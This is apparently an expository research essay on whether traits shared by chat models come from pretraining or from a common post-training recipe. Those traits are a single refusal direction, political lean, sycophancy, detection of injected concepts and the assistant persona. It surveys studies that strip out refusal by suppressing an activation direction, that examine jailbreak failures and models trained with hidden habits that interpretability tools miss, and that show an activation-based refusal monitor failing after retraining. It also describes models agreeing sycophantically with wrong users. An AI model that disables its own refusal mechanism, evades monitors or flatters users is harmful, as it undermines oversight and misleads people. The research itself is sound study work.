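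Other evidence suggests that chat training also reorganises what the model knows about harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* describes removing the weights behind harmful answers while limiting the damage to general usefulness. With the same small limit on damage, this reduced harmful output by 92.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but by only 47.5 per cent in its base model. Harmful behaviour was therefore easier to separate from the model's other behaviour after chat training. The paper also describes a refusal gate that alignment training installs, which fits poorly with the idea that chat training only strengthens an existing mechanism.

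A different experiment suggests that models learn to understand requests during pretraining. Researchers fine-tuned base models on answers alone, without the matching instructions. The models could still follow a wide range of instructions and reject unsafe ones. The answers must have included examples of refusals, but the models had to rely on pretraining to recognize which requests to refuse.

### A base model with documented data

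Undisclosed pretraining data is less of a concern for OLMo, because the Allen Institute publishes its data and the checkpoints between training stages. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tests these checkpoints on 60 requests from AdvBench. The base model refused little, and suppressing its refusal direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the requests, and suppressing the direction reduced its refusals. This effect grew after preference training and reinforcement learning, although the direction changed little.

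This result is weaker evidence than it looks that post-training created the mechanism, because a test that measures how far refusals fall can't show much in a model that rarely refuses. If a model refuses 3 requests out of 60, suppressing even a perfectly good refusal direction can lower the count by at most 3. Adding the fine-tuned model's direction to the OLMo base model would be more informative, since the same intervention made Kissane's base models refuse even when they had not done so before.

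### How much next-token prediction can explain

The ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is the part of refusal that most plausibly comes from next-token prediction. Arditi and colleagues found it in all four base models they examined, and it clearly helps a model predict text, since a page about making a weapon continues differently from one about making bread. Part of the separation surely comes from topic, but a model can still build a refusal mechanism on a representation of topic and danger.

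The tendency to refuse has weaker support. LLaMA 1 and Pythia both refused some harmful requests despite being trained without ChatGPT's answers, so a model can refuse without a company's safety policy or contamination. But both models were trained on human writing, in which people sometimes decline to help, and a network trained on text without refusals would have no basis for predicting one. The tendency to refuse therefore depends on what people write as well as on the training objective, and how often a base model refuses depends heavily on the prompt.

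Evidence that a single direction controls refusal in base models comes mainly from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the two models in Kissane's study whose pretraining data is least clear. Suppressing the direction failed in LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data is less likely to contain chatbot text, and OLMo refused too rarely for the test to measure much. The mechanism could still come from next-token prediction and be hard to detect in weak models that seldom refuse. But the same results would appear if chat training, or chatbot text in the pretraining data, connected an existing representation of harm to refusal. In that case, the thirteen chat models could have acquired this connection through their shared recipe, even though they did not need the recipe to recognise a harmful request.

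## What changes when only the post-training is changed?

Chat training may have connected the representation of harm to refusal. If so, a shared recipe could explain why thirteen chat models have a refusal direction. A researcher can test this by post-training copies of one base model in different ways and looking for the direction in each copy. The copies have the same pretraining text, architecture and size, so any difference between them must come from the post-training or from chance.

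A researcher who post-trains copies of one base model knows what post-training each copy received, although the base model may already have learned from chatbot refusals on the web. Results from another company's model are harder to interpret. If it lacks a refusal direction, the cause could be its recipe, its base model or its size, and if it has one, its developer may have picked up the usual recipe through another lab's text.

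The direction could also survive every change of post-training because of something particular to the base model, such as its pretraining text. So the test mainly helps evaluate the recipe explanation, and a researcher would have to repeat it on other base models to say much about next-token prediction in general.

A shared base also makes directions comparable across models, because copies of one base start out with the same coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that directions in separately trained small models match only after a rotation of the space. If this also holds for larger models, the cosine similarity between refusal directions from two separately pretrained models means little.

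### Refusal training and safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of safety training at OpenAI. The company used to train its models to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. The paper argues that this works badly when the user's intention is unclear. In its example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained this way, answered the neutral wording in full and refused the more suspicious one.

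Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. In the supervised stage, the model learns from examples that answer directly, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the answer's safety between 0 and 1, another scores its helpfulness, and training uses the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

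With invented scores, a detailed answer to a dangerous request might earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with safe alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A bare "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is therefore a poor answer here, although it was the right one under refusal training.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini. The models had the same architecture, pretraining text, amount of safety training and other post-training data, and differed only in the kind of safety training. Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking had safe-completion training, but it also differed from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability.

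Yuan and colleagues tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and openly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Someone who compared only the released models might have credited safe-completion training with a large gain on malicious prompts that the controlled pair does not show. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method works especially well with stronger models. That may be true, but GPT-5 Thinking could also be safer for reasons unrelated to the method.

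Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts, judging safety for themselves instead of applying OpenAI's policy. They could call a tie on helpfulness, so the helpfulness shares do not add up to 100%.

| Pair | Safety training | Answers judged safe | Judged the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | safe completion | 90% | 53% |
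| Released (o3) | refusal | 85% | 32% |
| Released (GPT-5 Thinking) | safe completion | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model also scored higher on helpfulness for malicious prompts, by more than one point on the automatic grader's four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Human reviewers, who did not use that scale, still preferred the safe-completion model, so the gain is probably real.

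Yuan and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their activations. The controlled pair would be nearly ideal for testing the refusal direction, but OpenAI has not released its weights. Safe-completion training might well leave a direction in place, because the model still has to withhold some content and a direction could represent how much. On the other hand, a model that can answer fully, partly or not at all has less need to commit to a stock opening. Both models in the pair also reason before they answer, and reasoning made the direction less reliable in the models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied.

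### One base model with different post-training

Earlier studies of how post-training changes a model's internals often examined one method at a time. Du and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which a model made less toxic with DPO kept the vectors that promote toxic text but learned many small offsets that bypass them. Du and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that Llama 2's base and chat versions have similar steering vectors for answering multiple-choice questions. Both results suggest that post-training mostly redirects what the base model already has.

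Du and colleagues compared two post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's own and one with supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3 data. In each model they computed a truth direction, the difference between average activations on true statements, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India", and on false ones. The base model's truth direction classified statements in the post-trained models about as well as their own directions did. On statements about cities, for example, it classified 85.3 per cent correctly in the Tülu model, against 84.5 per cent for that model's own direction. In Meta's model the figures were 95.9 and 94.7 per cent. Adding the base model's direction also switched the models' answers between true and false as effectively as adding their own directions did. The truth direction therefore transferred from the base model to the post-trained model under both recipes.

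Post-training did not preserve the refusal direction in the same way. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to those of both post-trained models, and the two post-trained models responded differently to the same interventions even though they started from the same weights. Suppressing each model's own direction almost stopped Meta's model from refusing harmful requests, but cut the Tülu model's refusals only from 99 to 79 per cent. A badly chosen direction does not easily explain the Tülu result, because the same direction was much more effective in Meta's model. The Tülu model may have other ways of refusing that one vector does not capture.

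This is fairly direct evidence that the sufficiency claim depends on post-training, but it comes from one model per recipe and 100 harmful requests, and it does not show which part of the recipe matters. Du and colleagues found that adding the base model's direction made the Tülu model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests but had little effect on Meta's model. They suggest that Meta's DPO stage may have made its model less inclined to refuse. But Meta also used different data, which could have had the same effect.

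*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* examines one ingredient of post-training, the opening words of the refusals in the training data. During supervised fine-tuning, the loss on the first word of a refusal pushes the model's last-layer activation toward the model's output vector for that word. If all the refusals begin with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in much the same direction. The paper uses stable rank to measure how widely these pushes spread. For the opening words, stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", about 1.4 if 70 per cent do, and 4 if four openings are equally common.

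Refusal can be harder to suppress when refusals open with different words, as a toy example shows. Suppose harmless requests sit at (0, 0), training on "Sorry" moves a harmful request to (1, 0), and training on "I" moves it to (0, 1). If all refusals open with "Sorry", the refusal direction is (1, 0), and suppressing it returns every harmful request to (0, 0). If half open with each word, the average harmful request is at (0.5, 0.5). Suppressing that direction moves a "Sorry" request to (0.5, −0.5), which still differs from a harmless request, so the model may still refuse.

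Experiments on OLMo 2 1B were consistent with this account, although the pushes only partly matched the refusal direction. Fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings tended to spread the activations over more directions and weaken the effect of suppressing a single one. Developers can easily change how refusals begin, but the five families in the 2024 study usually opened theirs with one of a few stock phrases. This shared wording may partly explain why the original finding was of a "single" direction. The evidence comes from one small model, and more varied openings weakened the intervention without disabling it, so the results do little to undermine the claim that a direction influences refusal.

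Other work has compared more training methods, but on a different kind of refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares an unmodified model that takes images and text with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning and three preference methods (DPO, ORPO and SimPO). It tests whether the models decline questions when the image does not provide enough evidence. Son and colleagues found that the directions for ignorance refusals and safety refusals overlap substantially, so methods that change one kind of refusal may change the other, but that would need a separate test.

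### Models with the same behaviour and different internals

Two models with the same habit may have different internals. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results of interpretability tools depend on how a model acquired its habit. The study used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have an unusual habit. The habits were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military.

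The study covers 61 models, up from 54 in its first version, built with seven training techniques. One technique changed part of the original DPO data for OLMo 2 1B, so the model picked up a habit during its normal post-training. The other six added the habit afterwards through DPO, imitation of conversations that showed it, or training on documents that mentioned it indirectly, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of the model with altered DPO data.

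They then looked for the habits with four tools. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also used activation steering, adding the average difference between the altered and original models' activations to see whether the habit appeared in answers about other subjects. The other two tools translate activations into words.

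The results varied widely between techniques even though the models' behaviour matched. The model with altered DPO data was usually among the hardest for the oracles and steering to read. The ranking of the other techniques changed from one habit to the next, and sometimes also when the team switched the base model to Google's Gemma 3 1B. New training data written by a language model made the submarine habit harder to detect under every technique.

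Distillation had a particularly large effect. The team trained another 96 models on answers written by teacher models that already had the habits, either from training or from a prompt. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3 per cent of the time in students of trained teachers. The gap is relevant to chat models because many developers train on text written by other models, and a tool that works on a directly trained model might miss the same habit in a distilled one.

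These results show that matching behaviour is not enough to predict what an interpretability tool will find, but they do not show that the habits work by different mechanisms. The tools mostly looked for traces of a habit in activations or answers on unrelated subjects, whereas the refusal experiments examine activations on the requests that cause a refusal. Two models could produce a habit in the same way and still differ in how much of it appears on unrelated subjects.

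*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) had already found that training on a narrow subject affects activations even on unrelated text. One of its 33 models was trained on number sequences to prefer cats, and the differences in its activations on random web text translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed such traces. Szablewski and colleagues found mixing less dependable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it made the trained habit substantially harder to detect in two, easier in two, and about as easy as before in four.

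The 2025 paper warns that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with ordinary chat training. The warning also applies to refusal experiments. A researcher who fine-tunes a base model only on refusals might find one unusually clean direction because the training data had a single theme.

### Recipe effects and random variation

Two training runs with the same recipe can produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, both controlled by a random seed. Suppose suppressing the refusal direction stops 60 per cent of refusals in a model trained with one recipe and 69 per cent in a model trained with another. If repeated runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so a gap of 9 could easily be chance. With three runs of each recipe,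 the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 4.9 points, and the same gap is stronger evidence that the recipes differ.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how refusal varies among models given the same safety training. They used 75 base models with one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data mixtures with three seeds each, and ran the same safety training on each with two seeds. They then measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse each of a few thousand jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to defeat safety training.

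| What differs between two models | Average correlation of their failures |
|---|---|
| only the post-training seed | 0.984 |
| the pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| the pretraining data as well | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed altered which jailbreaks worked far more than changing the post-training seed did. The same gap appeared when Chang and colleagues used other safety data. Changing the pretraining data made only a little further difference to which jailbreaks worked, but it had a large effect on how often a model failed overall.

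A researcher who compares two recipes on two separately pretrained bases could thus mistake chance differences from pretraining for an effect of the recipe, even if both bases learned from the same text. Using one base removes that error, and the remaining variation from the post-training seed was small. However, Chang and colleagues' post-training seeds changed only the order of the examples, and their correlations describe which prompts a model refuses. Refusal directions might be more or less stable than the pattern of refused prompts.

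Szablewski and colleagues have some evidence about internals. They trained the cake models with the data in three different orders, and their tools gave similar results each time. The results varied much less between orders than between techniques. But the tools detected the cake habit poorly, which left little room for the results to vary.

Small differences in the base model can also go unnoticed until a later stage of post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six branches of one pretraining run that differ only in its final stretch. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the six were within a few points of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. After the same DPO, their refusal rates diverged, and the branch named for safety refused harmful requests most consistently. A statistic that compares variation between branches with variation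 between seeds rose from 3.3 after fine-tuning to 16.4 under DPO. A recipe's effect on one base may therefore not hold on another, even if the two look alike.

### The missing experiment on refusal

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of the shared-recipe explanation of the refusal direction. It would start with one base model whose pretraining data is public and contains as little chatbot text as possible. Researchers would train copies of it to decline the same requests by different methods: imitation of stock refusals, imitation of varied refusals, safe-completion training, and reinforcement learning without any written refusals. Each method would need several seeds, enough ordinary training data to avoid the artefacts of narrow fine-tuning, and similar final refusal rates. The researchers would then test the claims of separation, influence and sufficiency in every copy.

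If one direction accounted for refusal in all the copies, neither stock wording nor the usual sequence of stages could be its cause. If one direction accounted for refusal only in the copies that imitated stock refusals, the thirteen results would mostly reflect a shared way of writing refusals. It is at least as likely that some direction would influence refusal in every copy but account for most of it in only a few.

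Some of the models needed for such a test already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists thirteen OLMo 3 checkpoints with seven billion parameters, all trained from the same base model. Six were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Their rewards covered mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mixture, so a researcher would probably have to add a reward for declining harmful requests to test whether refusal learned through reinforcement learning alone also lies along one direction.

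## Which other cross-model findings face the same doubt?

Researchers have reported other traits besides refusal in chat models from several companies. These models tend to give left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires and to agree with users who are wrong. Some can report that a researcher has altered their activations, and some have a direction in their activations that tracks how closely they keep to their usual assistant character. Any of these traits could come from a shared recipe, from learning from feedback or from next-token prediction, and the evidence suggests that different traits have different causes.

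### Left-of-centre answers to political tests

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 chat models, ten times each. The sample included models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, but excluded near-duplicates such as a second release of GPT-3.5. On the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian), the models averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre. The clearest exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as moderates.

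Rozado used GPT-3.5, itself a left-leaning chat model, to match each model's free-form answers to the questionnaire's options. This probably biased the results little, because GPT-3.5's labels agreed with Rozado's own on 93 per cent of a sample of 119 answers.

Rozado also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. They scored close to the centre, about where random answers would score. This is consistent with the lean coming from post-training, but Rozado calls the base-model results inconclusive because 42 per cent of the base models' responses were invalid, against 11 per cent for the chat models, and GPT-3.5's labels matched Rozado's on only 56 per cent of the base models' answers. Random answers average out near zero, so they can hide a lean. A base model with a true score of −4 that answered at random three quarters of the time would score about −1.

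*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found the same pattern on three questionnaires, with chat models left of centre and base models near the centre. Using three other methods, it found a very mild left lean in base models. Post-training may therefore enlarge a small lean already present in base models.

Rozado's fine-tuning experiment shows that post-training can easily shift a model's political lean. GPT-3.5 moved to the right after training on about 32,000 passages from conservative magazines, books and model-written answers, and to the left after similar training on left-leaning material. The lean therefore depends on which examples a developer uses, since learning from examples does not in itself force a model to the left.

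Rozado suggests two explanations for why so many developers' models ended up on the same side. The first is that ChatGPT's preferences may have spread to other models through training data that ChatGPT wrote, though Rozado doubts that this explains all 24. It could explain some, including Grok, which had picked up ChatGPT's answers from the web. The second is that instructions to annotators, or prevailing cultural norms, may have taught the models attitudes that they then extended to politics.

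Human approval alone is a less likely cause. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a study in which people perceived a leftward slant in many models' answers but preferred more neutral ones. If developers' raters shared that preference, training on their choices would move models towards the centre. The raters may have been unrepresentative, but the selection of raters is part of the post-training recipe.

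Newer tests mostly agree with Rozado's. *POW* (2025) reports that studies consistently find most models lean left on economics and are fairly liberal. It also cites work in which American models often aligned with progressive values, while Chinese models differed between their domestic and international versions. That difference is hard to explain by the training objective, since a developer would use much the same objective for both versions. A shared recipe, including text inherited from other chatbots, is the best explanation for the size of the lean.

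### Agreement with users who are wrong

Sycophancy has a more obvious link to the feedback objective, because raters may prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined assistants whose developers had all used human feedback, and looked for the cause in comparisons that Anthropic had collected. It described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. The reward model trained on such comparisons also rewarded truthful answers.

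Matching the user's beliefs is not always a fault, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this grader, whose verdicts matched the majority of human labels on about 92 per cent of 299 test cases, to three public collections of human preferences. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and how often it was less so, followed by the gap for the moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid.

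| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | crowdworkers imagining they wrote the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

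Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally prefer flattery. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often preferred the answer that went along with a bad moral claim, but Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the one that did not, which supports this conclusion. Developers who collect preferences differently could therefore produce models that differ in sycophancy, even though they all train on human feedback.

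A small gap in the data can still have a large effect on the model. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time. A reward model based only on agreeableness would score that answer about 0.35 higher. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(score advantage / penalty weight). With an illustrative weight of 0.1, an advantage of 0.35 multiplies the odds by about 33, raising a model's rate of agreement from 10 per cent to 79 per cent. Community Alignment's advantage of 0.10 would raise it only to 23 per cent. Real reward models also score accuracy and much else, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they show how optimisation can greatly amplify a mild preference.

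Bhattacharjee and colleagues' only training experiment found a modest effect. They had a language model grade answers for values such as empathy and social harmony, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on the grades. Grading instructions that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. The team had picked 20 values likely to favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

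Sycophancy can also pass between models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a student model with DPO on comparisons that contained no blatant examples of sycophancy. Changing which two teacher models wrote the preferred and rejected answers was enough to make the student sycophantic. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6 per cent of the time, so the student could not have learned sycophancy directly from those choices. Developers who use the same teachers could end up with sycophantic models even if no rater rewarded flattery.

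The evidence from base models conflicts. In 2022 Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported that their pretrained models repeated back a user's stated opinions about as often as models trained with human feedback. A blogger who ran a similar test on OpenAI's base models in 2023 found almost no such tendency. If Perez and colleagues are right, part of the tendency comes from learning to predict text, perhaps because people who write to each other often share opinions. Across 14 current models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

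Learning from feedback still looks like the best single explanation for the habit of agreeing, because it rewards agreement with almost any group of raters who like it. But the strength of the habit depends on the raters, the instructions and the teacher models.

### Reports of injected concepts

The introspection tests check whether a model can report on its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models at Anthropic. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network, and added the vector to its activations while asking whether it detected one.

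A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect something, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already started talking about bread could infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. None of the nine models claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. The base models Lindsey tested often claimed an injection when there was none, and none of them succeeded more often than it raised false alarms.

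An independent researcher tried to repeat the result in 2026 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and got no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. At low strengths the model wrote normally but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, perhaps from the character it gives Claude, which would make the result specific to Anthropic's models.

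A broader test casts doubt on the conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with 821 concepts. Llama claimed to detect an injection in up to 31.7 per cent of its coherent responses and named the right concept in up to 12.9 per cent, with no false alarms in 50 controls. Both rates peaked at layer 30 of 126. The independent researcher had tried only layers 70 to 100 and two concepts, "love" and "all caps".

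At layer 80, close to where the 400 trials were run, Lederman and Mahowald found the right concept in only 0.7 per cent of coherent responses. At that rate, 400 coherent responses would contain about three successes, and the chance of seeing none would be 6 per cent. If half the responses were nonsense, the chance of seeing none would rise to about 25 per cent. The null result is therefore about what one would expect from looking in the wrong layers. The independent researcher also ran a compressed version of the model's weights and acknowledged that this might have affected the result.

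Other groups also report positive results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found internal signs of detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two larger open models, though the signs weakened in the final layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found detection in an average of 38 per cent of trials in Google's Gemma 3 27B, with no false alarms. Lindsey is a co-author of that paper, so the two studies' methods were not chosen independently.

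Lederman and Mahowald also show that positive results need careful reading, because part of the effect is a tendency to answer yes to strange questions. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said it felt as if it had hands 29 per cent of the time, though it reported injected thoughts even more often. When the models claimed an injection but named the wrong concept, their most common guess was "apple", which made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. "Apple" was also among the most common false alarms in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. Models from three developers share this pattern, and nobody has established whether it comes from each other's text or from people's habit of using apples as examples.

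Macar and colleagues provide the best evidence on the cause, because they changed the post-training of one model at a time. They tested checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B from each training stage and found that neither the base model nor the supervised version could tell injections from controls. The ability first appeared after DPO. They then trained the supervised version further on 5,000 preference pairs, altering one feature of the training each time.

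| Further training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce the ability, so the comparison between better and worse answers seems to be what matters. The subject of the data hardly mattered. Removing any one of eight subjects, such as mathematics or safety, left an advantage of at least 8.3 points, and training on any one alone gave between 3.8 and 14.9. Applying DPO directly to the base model also worked, with an advantage of 8.4. Few other findings in this area have such direct evidence that the form of the training, rather than its content, is responsible.

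The recipe still affects how strong the ability is. DPO on Gemma's base model produced an advantage of 4.6 points at best, compared with 38.2 for Google's chat version. Suppressing the refusal direction in the chat version raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent at a weaker injection strength, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. Macar and colleagues infer that training models to deny having thoughts hides part of the ability. Anthropic's recipe may therefore explain why some Claude models did better than others, even if the ability does not depend on it. Most leading developers have since dropped DPO. A model trained only with automatic checks would be a good test of whether the ability requires training that compares answers in some way.

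On another task, a model performed well without any post-training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had models read nine numbered sentences, altered the activations on one of them and asked which it was. The base version of OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. Even before the network had any training, a simple classifier could identify the altered sentence from its activations 37.2 per cent of the time, because the network's design carries traces of the alteration forward to later tokens. The result was sensitive to the set-up, however, and the base model's score fell to 37.7 per cent when the alteration was made at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

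*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that small chat models from Alibaba, Meta and Google could all locate an injected concept among ten positions better than chance, but could not locate random vectors of the same size. OLMo must have been able to, since half of Rubin and colleagues' trials used random vectors. Even with a perfect score on the other half, it needed to get at least 79 per cent of those right to score 89.6 per cent overall. Different models may therefore use different signals to locate an alteration.

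Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but suggests that they may only be detecting and reporting irregularities, without representing their own states. Either way, models seem to need preference training to say whether an injection happened, but they can learn from pretraining to say where it happened.

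### The assistant persona

Chat models usually speak as a helpful, polite assistant, although they can play other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this default persona to a direction in the activations. The paper extracted vectors for a wide range of characters in open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and found that the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the assistant. It named this main direction of variation the Assistant Axis. The models' position on the axis was somewhat unstable, since deliberate prompting could push a model away from the assistant end and some ordinary conversations made it drift away gradually.

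Models from three developers again had the same structure, and all had been trained to be helpful assistants, so a shared recipe is an obvious possible explanation. But the researchers found a similar axis in base models, where it mainly favoured helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches. A base model has to predict dialogue by many kinds of speaker, so an axis that separates professional advisers from ghosts and prophets would help.

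Pretraining could then supply the axis, and post-training could place the model's default character near one end of it. If so, training a chat model to speak as a sarcastic pirate should leave the axis much the same but move the default position. If the axis disappeared or changed completely, that would count against this explanation.

The base-model evidence has the same weakness here as for refusal, because the axis in recent base models may partly reflect ChatGPT's manner as well as that of human advisers. The older base models Pythia and LLaMA 1 would provide a better test. Pythia can at least take on a version of the assistant role, since it refused far more often when the prompt described a helpful assistant.

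The persona may also affect the other findings. When Macar and colleagues rewrote their introspection test as a conversation between named characters or as a story, Gemma claimed to detect injections that had not happened. It made no false claims in its normal role, or when the researchers reversed or removed the roles. A trait measured only when a model speaks as the assistant may partly be a trait of the character its developers trained.

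| Finding | Where researchers saw it | What those models share | Base models | Root that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-of-centre political answers | 24 chat models from many developers, and newer models | probably similar instructions to annotators; in some cases ChatGPT's text | near the centre, or very slightly left | recipe, perhaps enlarging a slight lean from pretraining |
| Sycophancy | assistants from several developers | human feedback; sometimes the same teacher models | conflicting results | learning from feedback, with raters and teachers setting the strength |
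| Detecting injected concepts | Claude, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and OLMo | chat training, usually with comparisons between answers | cannot tell injections from controls, but can locate an altered sentence | preference training for detection; pretraining for location |
| Assistant persona as a direction | Gemma, Qwen and Llama | training to be a helpful assistant; recent web text | a similar direction that favours helpful human roles | next-token prediction for the direction; recipe for the default position on it |

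## Which models should a study test, and for which claim?

Researchers should decide what a claim is for before they choose which models to test, because the same evidence can be enough for one use and nearly useless for another. Take the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. A company that runs Llama 3 today needs the claim to be true of Llama 3. A company planning a model for two years from now needs it to be true of a model that nobody has trained yet, and whose developer will probably use different methods.

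The easiest claim to establish is that some model has a trait, because one model with the trait is enough. Milička observes that most claims tested on language models so far have been of this kind. Arditi and colleagues present their own result as close to this kind of claim. They warn that the result may not hold for untested models, especially larger, proprietary and future ones, although they use "language models" without qualification in their title.

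A broader claim is that today's chat models have a refusal direction. The thirteen results support this well for chat models from 2023 and 2024 with published weights. The shared recipe doesn't weaken this evidence, because the models that the claim covers share it too. But chat models have since changed. Many leading ones now reason before they answer, and the direction controls refusal less reliably in the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested.

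A claim about the next generation of models holds only if whatever produces the direction survives a change of training recipe. The thirteen models offer a little support for this, since the direction appeared with and without preference training and under several chat templates. But none of them was trained with safe completions or to copy a safety specialist, so they provide no evidence about those methods.

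The broadest claim covers any model trained on text and feedback, and the thirteen results hardly support it. It includes models unlike any in the sample, such as one whose raters dislike apologies or one trained without written refusals. As the worked example with assumed numbers showed, adding models with the same recipe gives no evidence for the objective over the recipe as the explanation. Trott mentions a precedent in cognitive science, where researchers long drew conclusions about people in general from samples dominated by English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

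### If every lab uses the recipe, does the root matter?

If every lab uses the same post-training recipe, a finding caused by that recipe holds for every model on the market. For claims about today's models, the cause of the finding then makes no practical difference.

The objection fails once recipes change, and they change quickly. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that almost all the standard parts of InstructGPT's recipe had changed within four years, at least as far as outsiders can tell. Developers now use few human-written example answers. Models probably supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, and reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning.

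The origin of a mechanism also matters when a safety method relies on it. Suppose a company measures how far each request moves its model's activations along the refusal direction and alerts staff when the reading exceeds 5. Harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2, so the monitor works. The company then trains its next model with safe completions, and harmful requests average 4. Most of the alerts stop, and staff could easily conclude that users are no longer sending harmful requests.

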